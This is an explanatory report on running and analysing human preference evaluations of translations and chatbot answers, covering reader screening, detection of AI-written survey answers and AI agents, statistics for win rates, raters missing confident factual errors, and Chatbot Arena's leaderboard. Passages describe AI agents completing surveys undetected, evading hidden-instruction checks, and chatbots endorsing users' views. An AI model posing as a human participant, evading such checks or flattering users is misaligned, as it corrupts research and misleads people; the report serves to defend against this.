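Ferstler and colleagues screened LAIT's readers much more closely. They hid a password in the guidelines and gave access only to people who sent it back. The software recorded reading time and flagged unusually fast scrolling. The researchers also ran the readers' reasons for their choices through Pangram, the detector of machine-written text, which flagged none. They excluded two readers for fast reading and thin comments, and recruited replacements.

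A password in the instructions shows only that someone read that far. Asking readers to explain their choice in writing on a practice pair is a better test of whether they understood the task. If someone writes "B is obviously the AI one", the evaluator can explain the task again before any votes count, so no data is lost.

Written reasons are also harder to fake than clicks, at least without a language model. A complaint about the phrase "plastic containers" shows that the reader saw it, whereas "I liked the flow" could describe any text. But comments also reveal which version the reader chose, so an evaluator who hopes the human translation will win may judge the comments in its favour to be more thoughtful.

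Each LAIT reader supplied two of the 30 excerpt comparisons. If the two excluded readers had finished both of their books and stayed in the study, the human version's 19 wins could have been anything from 15 to 23. To reduce the risk of bias, the software can replace "left" and "right" in the comments with neutral codes, and then someone who doesn't know which version came from the machine can judge the comments.

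### When a language model answers

Attention checks were designed to catch people who weren't concentrating. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that language models can follow complex instructions and may pass simple checks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers who work with language data or in related fields, 44% of whom had noticed crowd workers in their own studies using language models.

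How often people use AI to write their answers depends heavily on the recruitment site. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two sites in summer 2025 and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Only 50 people came from Prolific, so the true figure there could be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

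*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. That figure is an upper bound on the share who used a language model, since people copy text for other reasons too. But some answers were almost certainly machine-written, such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

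Other people hand over the whole survey to an AI agent, a program that reads the pages and clicks the answers itself. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried twelve tests for such agents and first gave them to 211 people in person. This was a sensible precaution, because some of the tests turned out to be too hard for people. The five best tests included:

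- typing that is too fast, too even or has too few keystrokes
- instructions in transparent text, which agents can read but people can't see
- questions that hardly any person could answer, so that a right answer suggests a machine

In the in-person group, 2.4% of participants failed at least one of the five checks. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among Mechanical Turk participants recruited through CloudResearch. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but evaluators will still find its data in published work.

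Even good tests exclude some honest people. If 2.4% of honest people on Prolific fail, about four in ten of the people who fail there are honest. Evaluators should therefore pay everyone who finishes, as Xu and Malkin did.

The tests can also miss agents. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that they never detected, although the agent cost $6.23 per survey and the pay was only $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues recommend changing the tests between studies so that nobody can prepare for them.

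Speed is a poor clue to chatbot use. Researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues relied on unusually fast completion as one of their most common signs, but Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that a time limit will catch them.

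A machine-written comment doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the preferred text. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly only 67% of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else, even though all the chatbots the researchers tried got it right. Xu and Malkin think some people used a model for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. Others may have read everything and asked a model to tidy their English. Either way, the comment doesn't show that the person read the texts, so it is reasonable to exclude that person if the instructions ruled out AI help.

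Votes from a model are worse than random clicks because they don't cancel out. GPT-4 preferred TransAgents' translations far more often than readers did. Suppose readers choose a machine translation 45% of the time and a model would choose it 65% of the time. If a fifth of the "readers" are models, the machine translation gets 49% of the votes, and the human translation's lead shrinks from 10 points to 2.

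Trying to prevent machine-written answers is easy, but its effect is uncertain. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI, they suspected none of using it, compared with four of the 50 they hadn't asked. That difference could be chance. The request did stop Claude, a commercial agent, in all 30 of its attempts, but Perplexity's agent still finished 7 of 30. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked badly, since 29% of people then gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

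A prominent warning about AI can also undo the blinding. It is better to include the request not to use AI among the general rules, for example "Please work alone, without help from other people, websites or chatbots", and to ask about AI use only after the last vote. Typing tests work only if participants type something, so the survey should ask for at least a few written reasons instead of relying entirely on tick boxes.

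### Fix the rules before seeing the votes

Suppose 100 readers each compare one pair of 150-word passages, and the evaluator sorts their invented votes by time:

| Time taken | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 seconds | 6 | 14 |
| 20 to 45 seconds | 17 | 8 |
| Over 45 seconds | 27 | 28 |

A gets 50% of the votes with no time limit, 55% with a 20-second limit and 49% with a 45-second limit. An evaluator who tries all three can pick the 20-second limit, which favours A, and defend it as a sensible precaution. This needn't be dishonest, because people look harder for faults in data that disappoint them.

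The evaluator should write down every exclusion rule before collecting votes, including the exact time limit, the number of failed checks allowed and whether new raters will replace excluded ones. A small pilot can help set the limits, as long as its votes don't count toward the result. The person or program that applies the rules shouldn't have access to the raters' choices. If an unforeseen problem appears later, such as fifty accounts sharing one internet address, the evaluator can add a rule but should say that it was added later and report the result with and without it.

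An exclusion rule can remove more votes for one system than for the other, even if the rule was fixed in advance. A reader may give up on a clumsy translation after one paragraph and quickly choose the other, which is a real preference. Evaluators can check for this by counting the excluded votes for each system, because people who didn't read should split about evenly when the texts are placed in random order. If a minimum reading time removes 200 votes and 140 of them were for system B, it probably removed many real preferences. The report should give the number of people excluded under each rule and the win rate before and after the exclusions.

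Excluding readers because they often disagree with the majority is a mistake, even if the evaluator sets the rule in advance. The rule makes sense for questions with a right answer, but not for questions of taste. If 60 of 100 readers like a plain style and 40 like an ornate one, the 40 will be in the minority on almost every passage. Removing them would turn a 60% preference for the plain version into a nearly unanimous one. LAIT's pairs of readers often disagreed about a whole excerpt, and a disagreement doesn't show which reader, if either, was careless.

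## Counting the votes: agreement, dependence and sample size

After the exclusions, the evaluator has choices from people who seem to have read both texts, and wants to know how other readers would choose. In LAIT, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 excerpt comparisons, or 63%. Thirty other comparisons would probably have given a different percentage. A confidence interval is the range of true percentages reasonably compatible with the one observed.

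### One percentage and its interval

The simplest interval starts from the standard error, which measures how far a percentage typically strays from the truth by chance. If *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of choices, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For 19 of 30 votes, the standard error is √(0.633 × 0.367 / 30), or 0.088. About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the 95% interval around 63% runs from 46% to 81%.

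This shortcut is slightly inaccurate in small samples. Ferstler and colleagues give an exact interval of 44% to 80%. The human version would win 19 or more of 30 comparisons only 2.5% of the time if its true share were 44%, and 19 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if its true share were 80%. The result is compatible with anything from an even split to readers choosing the human version four times out of five. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many choices.

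### Why 772 choices are not 772 opinions

Readers chose the human version in 522 of LAIT's 772 chunk comparisons. If readers had no preference, we would expect 386, with a standard deviation of 13.9 (half the square root of 772). The actual count is higher by 136 votes, or 9.8 standard deviations (its z-score), a gap that would almost never occur by chance.

The calculation assumes that no vote helps predict another, which is false here. The votes came from fifteen people reading fifteen books. Someone who dislikes a translator's long sentences on page 3 will probably dislike them on page 20.

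Ferstler and colleagues' model allows for this. It gives an odds ratio of 3.28 in favour of the human version (95% interval 1.41 to 7.59, p = 0.0056, z of about 2.8). The preference is still significant, but about 60 independent choices with the same 68% share would have been equally strong evidence.

Evaluators often overlook dependence between test items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test for language models in which many questions shared a passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

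### Random effects and cluster-robust errors

LAIT's model uses random effects. It predicts the log odds of a vote for the human version, which are 0 for an even split and positive when the human version is ahead. Leaving out a term for reading order, the formula is

log odds = *μ* + *r* + *b* + *c*.

Here *μ* (mu) is the general preference, *r* and *b* are how far this reader and this book lean one way or the other, and *c* is this reader's specific reaction to this book. The model treats the fifteen readers and the books as samples from larger populations, and estimates how much readers differ from each other and how much books do. The more they differ, the less certain the estimate of *μ*, because a different set of readers or books might have leaned the other way.

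An odds ratio of 3.28 means that a typical reader of a typical book would choose the human version 77% of the time. The raw figure is lower, at 68%, because it averages over all the books, including *Hooked*, where readers chose the human version only 12% of the time.

Cluster-robust standard errors are a simpler remedy. They leave the percentage alone and recalculate only its uncertainty, using the differences between whole groups of votes, called clusters. Suppose ten readers each judge ten pairs, and A gets 60 of the 100 votes:

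| Reader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference from 6 | +3 | +3 | +2 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

The squared differences add up to 64. Taking the square root, 8, and dividing by the 100 votes gives a clustered standard error of 0.08, compared with 0.049 from the ordinary formula. The ordinary interval, 50.4% to 69.6%, just excludes an even split, but the clustered interval, 44% to 76%, includes it.

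Even the clustered interval is too narrow with so few readers. *GYROval* (2026) cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues had only 28 trained writers, so they used CR2, a correction for small numbers of clusters.

### New readers, new texts or both

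A claim such as "readers prefer this system's translations" covers people and texts outside the study, so its interval needs to allow for differences between readers and between texts. An interval that allows only for differences between readers shows how other people might judge the same texts, while one that allows only for differences between texts shows how the same people might judge other texts. Even a thousand judgments can't support the claim if they all come from one reader or all concern one passage.

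Chakrabarty and colleagues clustered the votes by reader, so their main confidence intervals show how much the result might vary with new readers of the same passages. They also checked whether the result held for each author separately. The fine-tuned model got more than half of the votes on writing quality for 28 of the 30 authors. If the model were equally likely to win or lose with each author, a result at least this strong would occur in fewer than one in a million studies.

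*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) accounts for differences between readers and between story pairs. Seven students of English or psychology compared short stories by pairs of language models. In one set of 20 story pairs, GPT-5's stories got 60% of the 140 votes against GPT-4o's. The published interval, calculated with random effects for students and story pairs, is 43% to 78%, which includes 50%. Treating the votes as independent would give an interval of 52% to 68% and make the preference look clear.

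No formula can extend a result to people or texts unlike those in the study. LAIT's interval applies to other acclaimed novels and similar avid readers only if its fifteen novels and fifteen readers are reasonably typical of them. It doesn't apply to romance serials or people who read one book a year.

### How many votes a study needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a true preference of 55% and to have an 80% chance of a significant result if that preference exists. This chance is called the study's power. The calculation has three steps:

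1. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed share must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%.
2. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true share must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all.
3. Near an even split, the standard error is about 0.5/√*n*. Setting 2.8 × 0.5/√*n* equal to the 5-point lead gives √*n* = 28, so *n* is about 780.

The number rises steeply as the preference shrinks. Detecting 60% takes about 190 independent votes and detecting 52% takes about 4,900.

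Ready-made calculators can overestimate the sample size a preference evaluation needs. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates sample sizes for comparing two models' separate success rates. Its formula gives about 1,560 items per model to distinguish 55% from 50%. A preference evaluation needs fewer because it compares a single share of votes with 50%.

The 780 votes must be independent, which in practice means one vote per reader. If each reader judges several pairs, the evaluator has to multiply by the design effect,

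1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of votes per reader and *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between two votes by the same reader. If *ρ* is 0, readers have no personal leanings. If it is 1, each reader always votes for the same system. A correlation of 0.1 sounds small, but it means that readers' personal rates of choosing A have a standard deviation of about 16 points. Around an average of 55%, many people would choose A 40% of the time and many others 70%.

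With 50 votes per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. The study then needs 780 × 5.9, or about 4,600, votes from about 92 readers.

| Votes per reader | Design effect | Votes needed | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1,480 | 148 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 4,600 | 92 |
| 200 | 20.9 | 16,300 | 82 |

Going from 50 votes per reader to 200 reduces the number of readers needed by only ten. However many pairs each person judges, the study needs at least 78 people, because extra votes only add information about the same people's tastes. The same arithmetic applies to passages, so if all 92 readers judge the same few, the evaluator also has to allow for the correlation between votes on the same passage.

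A full comparison of two models in *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model, uses 800 samples judged by about 65 people, or about 12 each. If the votes were independent, 800 would be just enough to detect a 55% preference. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between votes by the same person and no ties, the 800 votes are equivalent to about 375 independent ones, and the smallest preference they would reliably detect is about 57%.

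A small pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation, but an estimate that is too low makes the planned sample too small. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of programming models, based its sample size on the number of runs instead of the number of tasks. With 13 runs per task, the design effects were between 2.4 and 12.4, so the planned power no longer applied.

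When clusters are large, even a tiny correlation within them can greatly increase the sample size needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models on a test with about 859 questions per subject. For one pair of models, a correlation of about 0.04 within subjects raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621.

### What majority voting does to a win rate

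Many studies collect several votes on each passage and record only the winner. Suppose five readers judge each passage, and each has a 55% chance of preferring A. A wins the passage if it gets three, four or five votes:

- three votes: 10 × 0.55³ × 0.45² = 33.7%
- four votes: 5 × 0.55⁴ × 0.45 = 20.6%
- five votes: 0.55⁵ = 5.0%

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which readers vote for A. In total, A wins 59.3% of passages with 55% of the votes. With eleven readers per passage it would win about 63%, and with 101 about 84%, even though readers' tastes are the same. A majority-based win rate therefore depends on the size of the panel and can't be compared with a share of votes.

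This matters for TransAgents because its 52.1% is a share of passages, each decided by majority vote. If exactly five people had judged each passage, with no ties and the same chance of a vote for TransAgents on every passage, 52.1% of passages would correspond to about 51.1% of votes. But Wu and colleagues had at least five readers per passage and recorded even splits as ties, and passages surely differed in how well TransAgents translated them. Its share of individual votes could therefore have been higher than 52.1% or below half. LAIT's 32% for the machine is a share of individual choices, so the difference between the two figures is meaningless.

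Wu and colleagues give no interval for the 52.1%. With 263 independent passages, it would be about 46% to 58%. But the passages came from only twelve novels, and TransAgents did far better in some genres than in others. If we assume a correlation of 0.1 between passages from the same novel, the interval widens to about 42% to 63%. Even if ties put the break-even point a little below 50%, the study is weak evidence that readers of such novels prefer TransAgents.

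Majorities are also fragile when there are few voters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two experts on a five-point preference scale. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so the "majority" in about half of them depended on the tie-breaking rule.

A better method is to record how the readers split. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) uses soft voting, which averages the votes on each passage. If three of five readers choose A, the passage counts as 0.6 of a win for A instead of a whole one. Averaging these shares over passages gives each passage equal weight, and the result doesn't grow with the number of readers.

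### Working out kappa

Suppose two readers judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Reader 2 chose A | Reader 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 chose A | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| Reader 1 chose B | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agreed on 33 + 23 pairs, or 56%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Reader 1 chose A 60% of the time and Reader 2 did so 50% of the time, so if their choices were unrelated, both would choose A on 30% of pairs and both would choose B on 20%, for 50% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

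(0.56 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.12.

With only 100 pairs of texts, the 95% interval for this kappa runs from about −0.07 to 0.31, so these two readers may agree no more often than they would by chance. For more than two readers, Fleiss' kappa averages the agreement over all pairs of readers.

As the general readers of fine-tuned fiction showed, a kappa near 0.1 is compatible with a clear overall preference, but it makes a small panel's verdict on a single passage unreliable. If *k* readers judge each passage and the correlation between two readers' votes on it is *ρ*, the expected correlation between the average votes of two such panels is

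*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

If the correlation between two readers' votes on the same passage is 0.1 (it is usually close to kappa), the reliability of a panel's vote share is 0.36 with five readers and 0.69 with twenty. Finding out which passages need revising therefore takes far more readers per passage than estimating an overall win rate.

Different measures of agreement can give very different values for the same votes. Ferstler and colleagues use AC1, which assumes less agreement by chance than kappa does when votes are lopsided. For LAIT's chunks, where paired readers agreed 64% of the time, AC1 is 0.355. Kappa, calculated from the same published percentages, is about 0.17, the same as in TransAgents' comparison with the human reference. A reader who compared LAIT's published AC1 with TransAgents' published kappa would wrongly conclude that LAIT's readers agreed twice as much.

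### Noise or stable differences in taste

Kappa alone can't show whether readers disagree because they choose almost at random or because they have consistent but different tastes. An evaluator can tell which by looking at each reader's votes across many pairs.

The seven students in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* agreed hardly more than chance would predict, with an average Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.07. But one student chose the newer "reasoning" models' stories in 80% of the 60 pairs, and another in 37%. If all seven had shared the average tendency of 55%, nearly all their figures would have fallen between about 43% and 68%. Random clicking can't explain the wider spread, because it would move everyone's figure towards 50%.

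Showing readers the same pair twice is a more direct way to distinguish differences in taste from noise. If readers make the same choice 85% of the time when they see a pair again a week later, but agree with one another only 55% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from taste. If they repeat their own choices only 57% of the time, most of it is noise.

More votes on each passage will average out noise, but readers with different tastes will still disagree. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* calls a majority vote a "fragile artifact" of who happened to take part when readers disagree like this. A chart of how often each reader chose A is more useful, because a 60% average for A could mean that everyone leans slightly towards it or that six readers in ten nearly always choose it.

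### Testing whether two texts are equally popular

A small study can easily miss a real preference, so a non-significant difference does not show that two texts are equally popular. To support that claim, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, which assumes a meaningful difference in preference unless the data show otherwise.

The evaluator first decides which preferences are too small to matter. A publisher, for example, might set the range at 45% to 55%. The two texts are equivalent within that margin if the evaluator can rule out, at the 5% level in each case, both a true share of 45% or less and a true share of 55% or more. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on one side.

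*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) provides figures to try this on. An education researcher compared labels that people and language models had assigned to teachers' messages, without knowing which were which. Excluding ties, the researcher preferred the human labels in 265 of 515 cases (51.5%, 95% interval 47.0% to 55.9%, p = 0.537). Liu and colleagues interpreted this as no overall preference.

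The 90% interval is about 47.8% to 55.1%, so the result easily passes a test with limits of 40% and 60% but narrowly fails one with limits of 45% and 55%. The votes therefore rule out a large preference, but not quite one of five points. They all came from one person, so we can't tell from them how other experts would choose. The even split is also an average over five models, whose individual win rates against the human labels ranged from 37% to 59%.

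The result depends on the limits, so the evaluator must set them before seeing the votes, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does for its own equivalence tests. Narrower limits require more votes. If readers are evenly split, a test with limits of 45% and 55% needs about 860 independent votes to have an 80% chance of passing. If each reader casts 50 votes and the correlation between votes by the same reader is 0.1, the test needs about 5,100 votes from about 100 readers.

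With the publisher's limits of 45% and 55%, the evaluator can read the conclusion from the interval, provided it allows for repeated readers and texts. Using the 95% interval for both questions is slightly stricter for equivalence, but simpler:

| 95% interval for A's share | What the evaluator can say |
|---|---|
| 56% to 64% | Readers prefer A by enough to matter |
| 51% to 54% | Readers prefer A, but too slightly to matter |
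| 47% to 53% | Any preference is too small to matter |
| 44% to 80% | The study can't show whether readers have a preference |

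## When readers prefer the worse chatbot answer

Even a precise win rate shows only what readers prefer. A chatbot answer can also be wrong, and the person reading it often can't tell. Suppose someone asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" and gets two invented answers:

- E: Yes, you can safely take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. Take it with food, drink plenty of water and follow the dose on the packet.
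- F: That depends on the tablets. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some of these medicines, harm the kidneys. Ask a pharmacist first.

A pharmacist would choose F. Someone who knows nothing about the drugs may well choose E, which sounds confident and gives the answer they were hoping for. Looking up the claim takes longer than reading both answers, so it is easier to judge them by tone, length and layout, or by how far they agree with what the reader already thinks.

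Length and confidence are somewhat useful signs of knowledge when people talk to each other, since a doctor usually has more to say about medicine than a neighbour does, and says it more confidently. They are less useful with a language model, which can write a long, confident answer whether or not its facts are right.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes raters miss factual errors. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and uncertain in some answers, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowd workers on Prolific then marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused to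 help, they found these rates of factual error:

| Instruction to the model | Answers with an error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers thought the cautious answers were the least accurate, while the researchers thought they were the most accurate. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

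Simple carelessness doesn't seem to explain the workers' figures. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues planted answers to a different question, and workers rated these lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But checking an answer's facts takes much longer than noticing that it is off the subject, and most workers apparently didn't check, although the instructions asked them to use Wikipedia or Google.

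The researchers' percentages in the table are less certain than the workers'. They imply errors in 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 authoritative ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers were also checking answers for their own study. The safer conclusion is that workers missed most of the factual errors in authoritative answers and noticed more of them in cautious ones.

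Factual errors also had little effect on overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers identify errors in answers and a separate group score the answers from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Because the first group had spotted these errors, the small effect can't be due only to mistakes that nobody could see. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji showed raters deliberately flawed answers and found that they preferred those with factual errors to those that were too short or ungrammatical.

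### Longer answers seem more factual

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied which features of an answer people reward, using ratings that 1,396 people gave in late 2023. Each person wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models and scored them from 1 to 100.

Length was most strongly linked to the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other answers to the same message scored 5.6 points higher, after allowing for which model wrote it, its position on the screen and its other features. Answers with more lists and headings scored 1.9 points higher, and those with more refusal language scored 2.1 points lower.

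People then judged how factual and informative their favourite answer was. Their judgements again correlated most strongly with the answer's length, and almost not at all with its density of numbers and names. Yet the same people had given factual, informative answers an average importance of 89 out of 100.

This result doesn't show that padding fooled people. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, and at that length a longer answer may be more useful. The survey also asked about "factual" and "informative" together, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true. Tastes also differed, with people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations giving length less weight.

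Length and confidence can't explain every preference for machine-written text. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) had 99 Americans compare pairs of articles correcting false claims about the pandemic, one published by a fact-checking organisation and the other written by a language model. The researchers chose pairs of similar length and did not mention AI until the end.

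About 62% of people preferred the models' articles for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness, although these articles generally expressed less certainty. Readers liked their structure and neutral tone.

No expert compared the pairs, so we can't say whether the readers chose the worse articles. Computer measures of persuasion and moral language favoured the professionals, but these don't measure accuracy. Even when given examples, the models failed to identify about 6% of the false claims as false. An evaluator would need to know whether readers rejected the articles containing those mistakes.

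### Emotional support: what trained and untrained raters see

Agreement with the user is harder to recognise as a fault than a factual error is. Suppose a woman writes that her sister forgot her birthday and has never cared about her. The chatbot could comfort her by replying "That must have hurt." Replying "You're right, she has never cared" also sounds kind, but it confirms a judgement about the sister when the chatbot has only one message about her.

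In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied such answers. They had GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times: as a close friend, as a therapist and with no assigned role. Two other language models then scored the answers. The "friend" agreed more with the writer's view of events and offered fewer other ways to see them than the model did with no role, while the "therapist" agreed less and offered more.

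The researchers then showed some of these answers to 94 untrained American adults, and had two clinically trained raters mark 60 of them. These are the results for the untrained raters' majority votes:

| Behaviour in the answer | Noticed when both experts had marked it | Correctly judged absent when the experts had |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting the writer | 86% | 59% |
| Offering another way to see things | 67% | 80% |
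| Endorsing the writer's view, or heightening the emotion | 60% | 86% |

The 60% is 18 of 30 instances, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%. The experts also found endorsement hard to judge. They agreed with each other at only 0.40 on weighted kappa, compared with 0.80 for comforting. The average untrained score agreed with the average expert score about as well, at 0.41, though averaging inflates that figure. These results don't show that only experts can judge endorsement reliably.

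The untrained raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. An evaluator who asked only about helpfulness would have missed the difference in how the two answered. The ratings don't show that people prefer endorsement, and endorsement isn't always bad, since the writer may have been treated unfairly. The raters were also reading about other people's troubles, and someone who reads that they were right about their own sister may react more strongly.

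Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* that the website's crowdsourced votes on chatbot answers agreed well with those of expert raters. They used the site's first 240,000 or so votes, cast when the gaps between models were probably easier to see than those between today's leading models.

### How anonymous votes become a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns visitors' votes into a public ranking of models. A visitor types a question, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking.

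These voters have one advantage over crowd workers because they wrote the questions and know what they wanted. Someone who asks for a program can run it before voting. But the site doesn't require anyone to check an answer, and its visitors are self-selected.

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and rates the language models on a scale like the one used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points and Qwen 3.8 Max was 22nd with 1480. A 27-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes between two models, excluding ties. The top two models were two points apart, well within the margin of error. Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks for each model as well as a single rank.

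### Adjusting for length and formatting

A model can gain votes by writing longer answers with more headings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site allows for this. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that A beats B are ln *a* − ln *b*, where *a* and *b* are the models' strengths. The adjustment adds a term for style. For length alone, the formula is

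log odds = ln *a* − ln *b* + *γd*.

Here *d* is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their total length, and *γ* (gamma) is the effect of length on votes. Dividing by the total makes a 20-word difference count for much more between short answers (0.33 for 40 words against 20) than between long ones (0.02 for 520 against 500). The full version also has terms for headings, bold type and lists.

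Suppose A's answers are always three times as long as B's, so that *d* is 0.5, and A wins 60% of the votes. A's log odds of winning are 0.41. If *γ* is 0.5, length contributes 0.25, leaving 0.16. The model predicts that A would win 54% of the votes if the answers were equally long.

*γ* can be estimated from the votes because the difference in length varies between comparisons. If a model wins more often than usual when its answer is unusually long, the fitted *γ* is positive. Length mattered far more than formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

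The adjustment treats the whole effect of length as style, so it can remove credit a model deserved when its longer answer won by including a warning or reasoning step that the shorter one left out. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised trials. For example, an evaluator could have someone shorten a random half of the answers without removing any content, then compare how often the long and short versions win.

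Other features that sway readers still affect the score unless the formula has a term for them. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends the method to emojis and emotional tone. Terms like these can't correct for a false claim that voters didn't notice. If E and F had the same length and layout, the adjustment wouldn't change E's votes.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

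A leaderboard that companies care about also gives them reasons to aim for it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models. They made three main complaints:

- A few companies could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.
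- Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. Training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.
- The site had quietly stopped showing 205 models to voters, which could make the rankings less reliable.

Arena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. It also pointed out that a language model, not people, had judged the test that produced the 49.9% figure. This objection is fair because the experiment doesn't show how much the training would have raised a score based on human votes.

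The two sides disagreed mainly about how large an effect private testing has. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions and each gets 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena requires. By chance alone, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the highest would be about 22 points too high on average. That is nearly as large as the gap between first and 20th place in September 2026.

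Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in after the release. That is true of any gain due to luck, because a version that scored high by chance won't keep that advantage. Singh and colleagues had also submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1069 and 1054. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, but a company exploits this kind of random difference when it publishes only its best score.

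Private testing has another effect, which new votes can't remove. If the versions really differ in how much voters like them, the company will release the one voters like most, and its high score will last. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, but it does so only if the version voters prefer is also the better one.

### Where the leaderboard stood in late 2026

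Arena's rules as of April 2026 (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*) still allow companies to test several unreleased versions of a model. If a company releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, its ranking software and part of its data. It still gives companies the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models.

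*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that the company behind the ranking was bringing in revenue from paid evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year. Its customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks. This makes it more important that outsiders can check the ranking, though it doesn't show that the ranking is biased.

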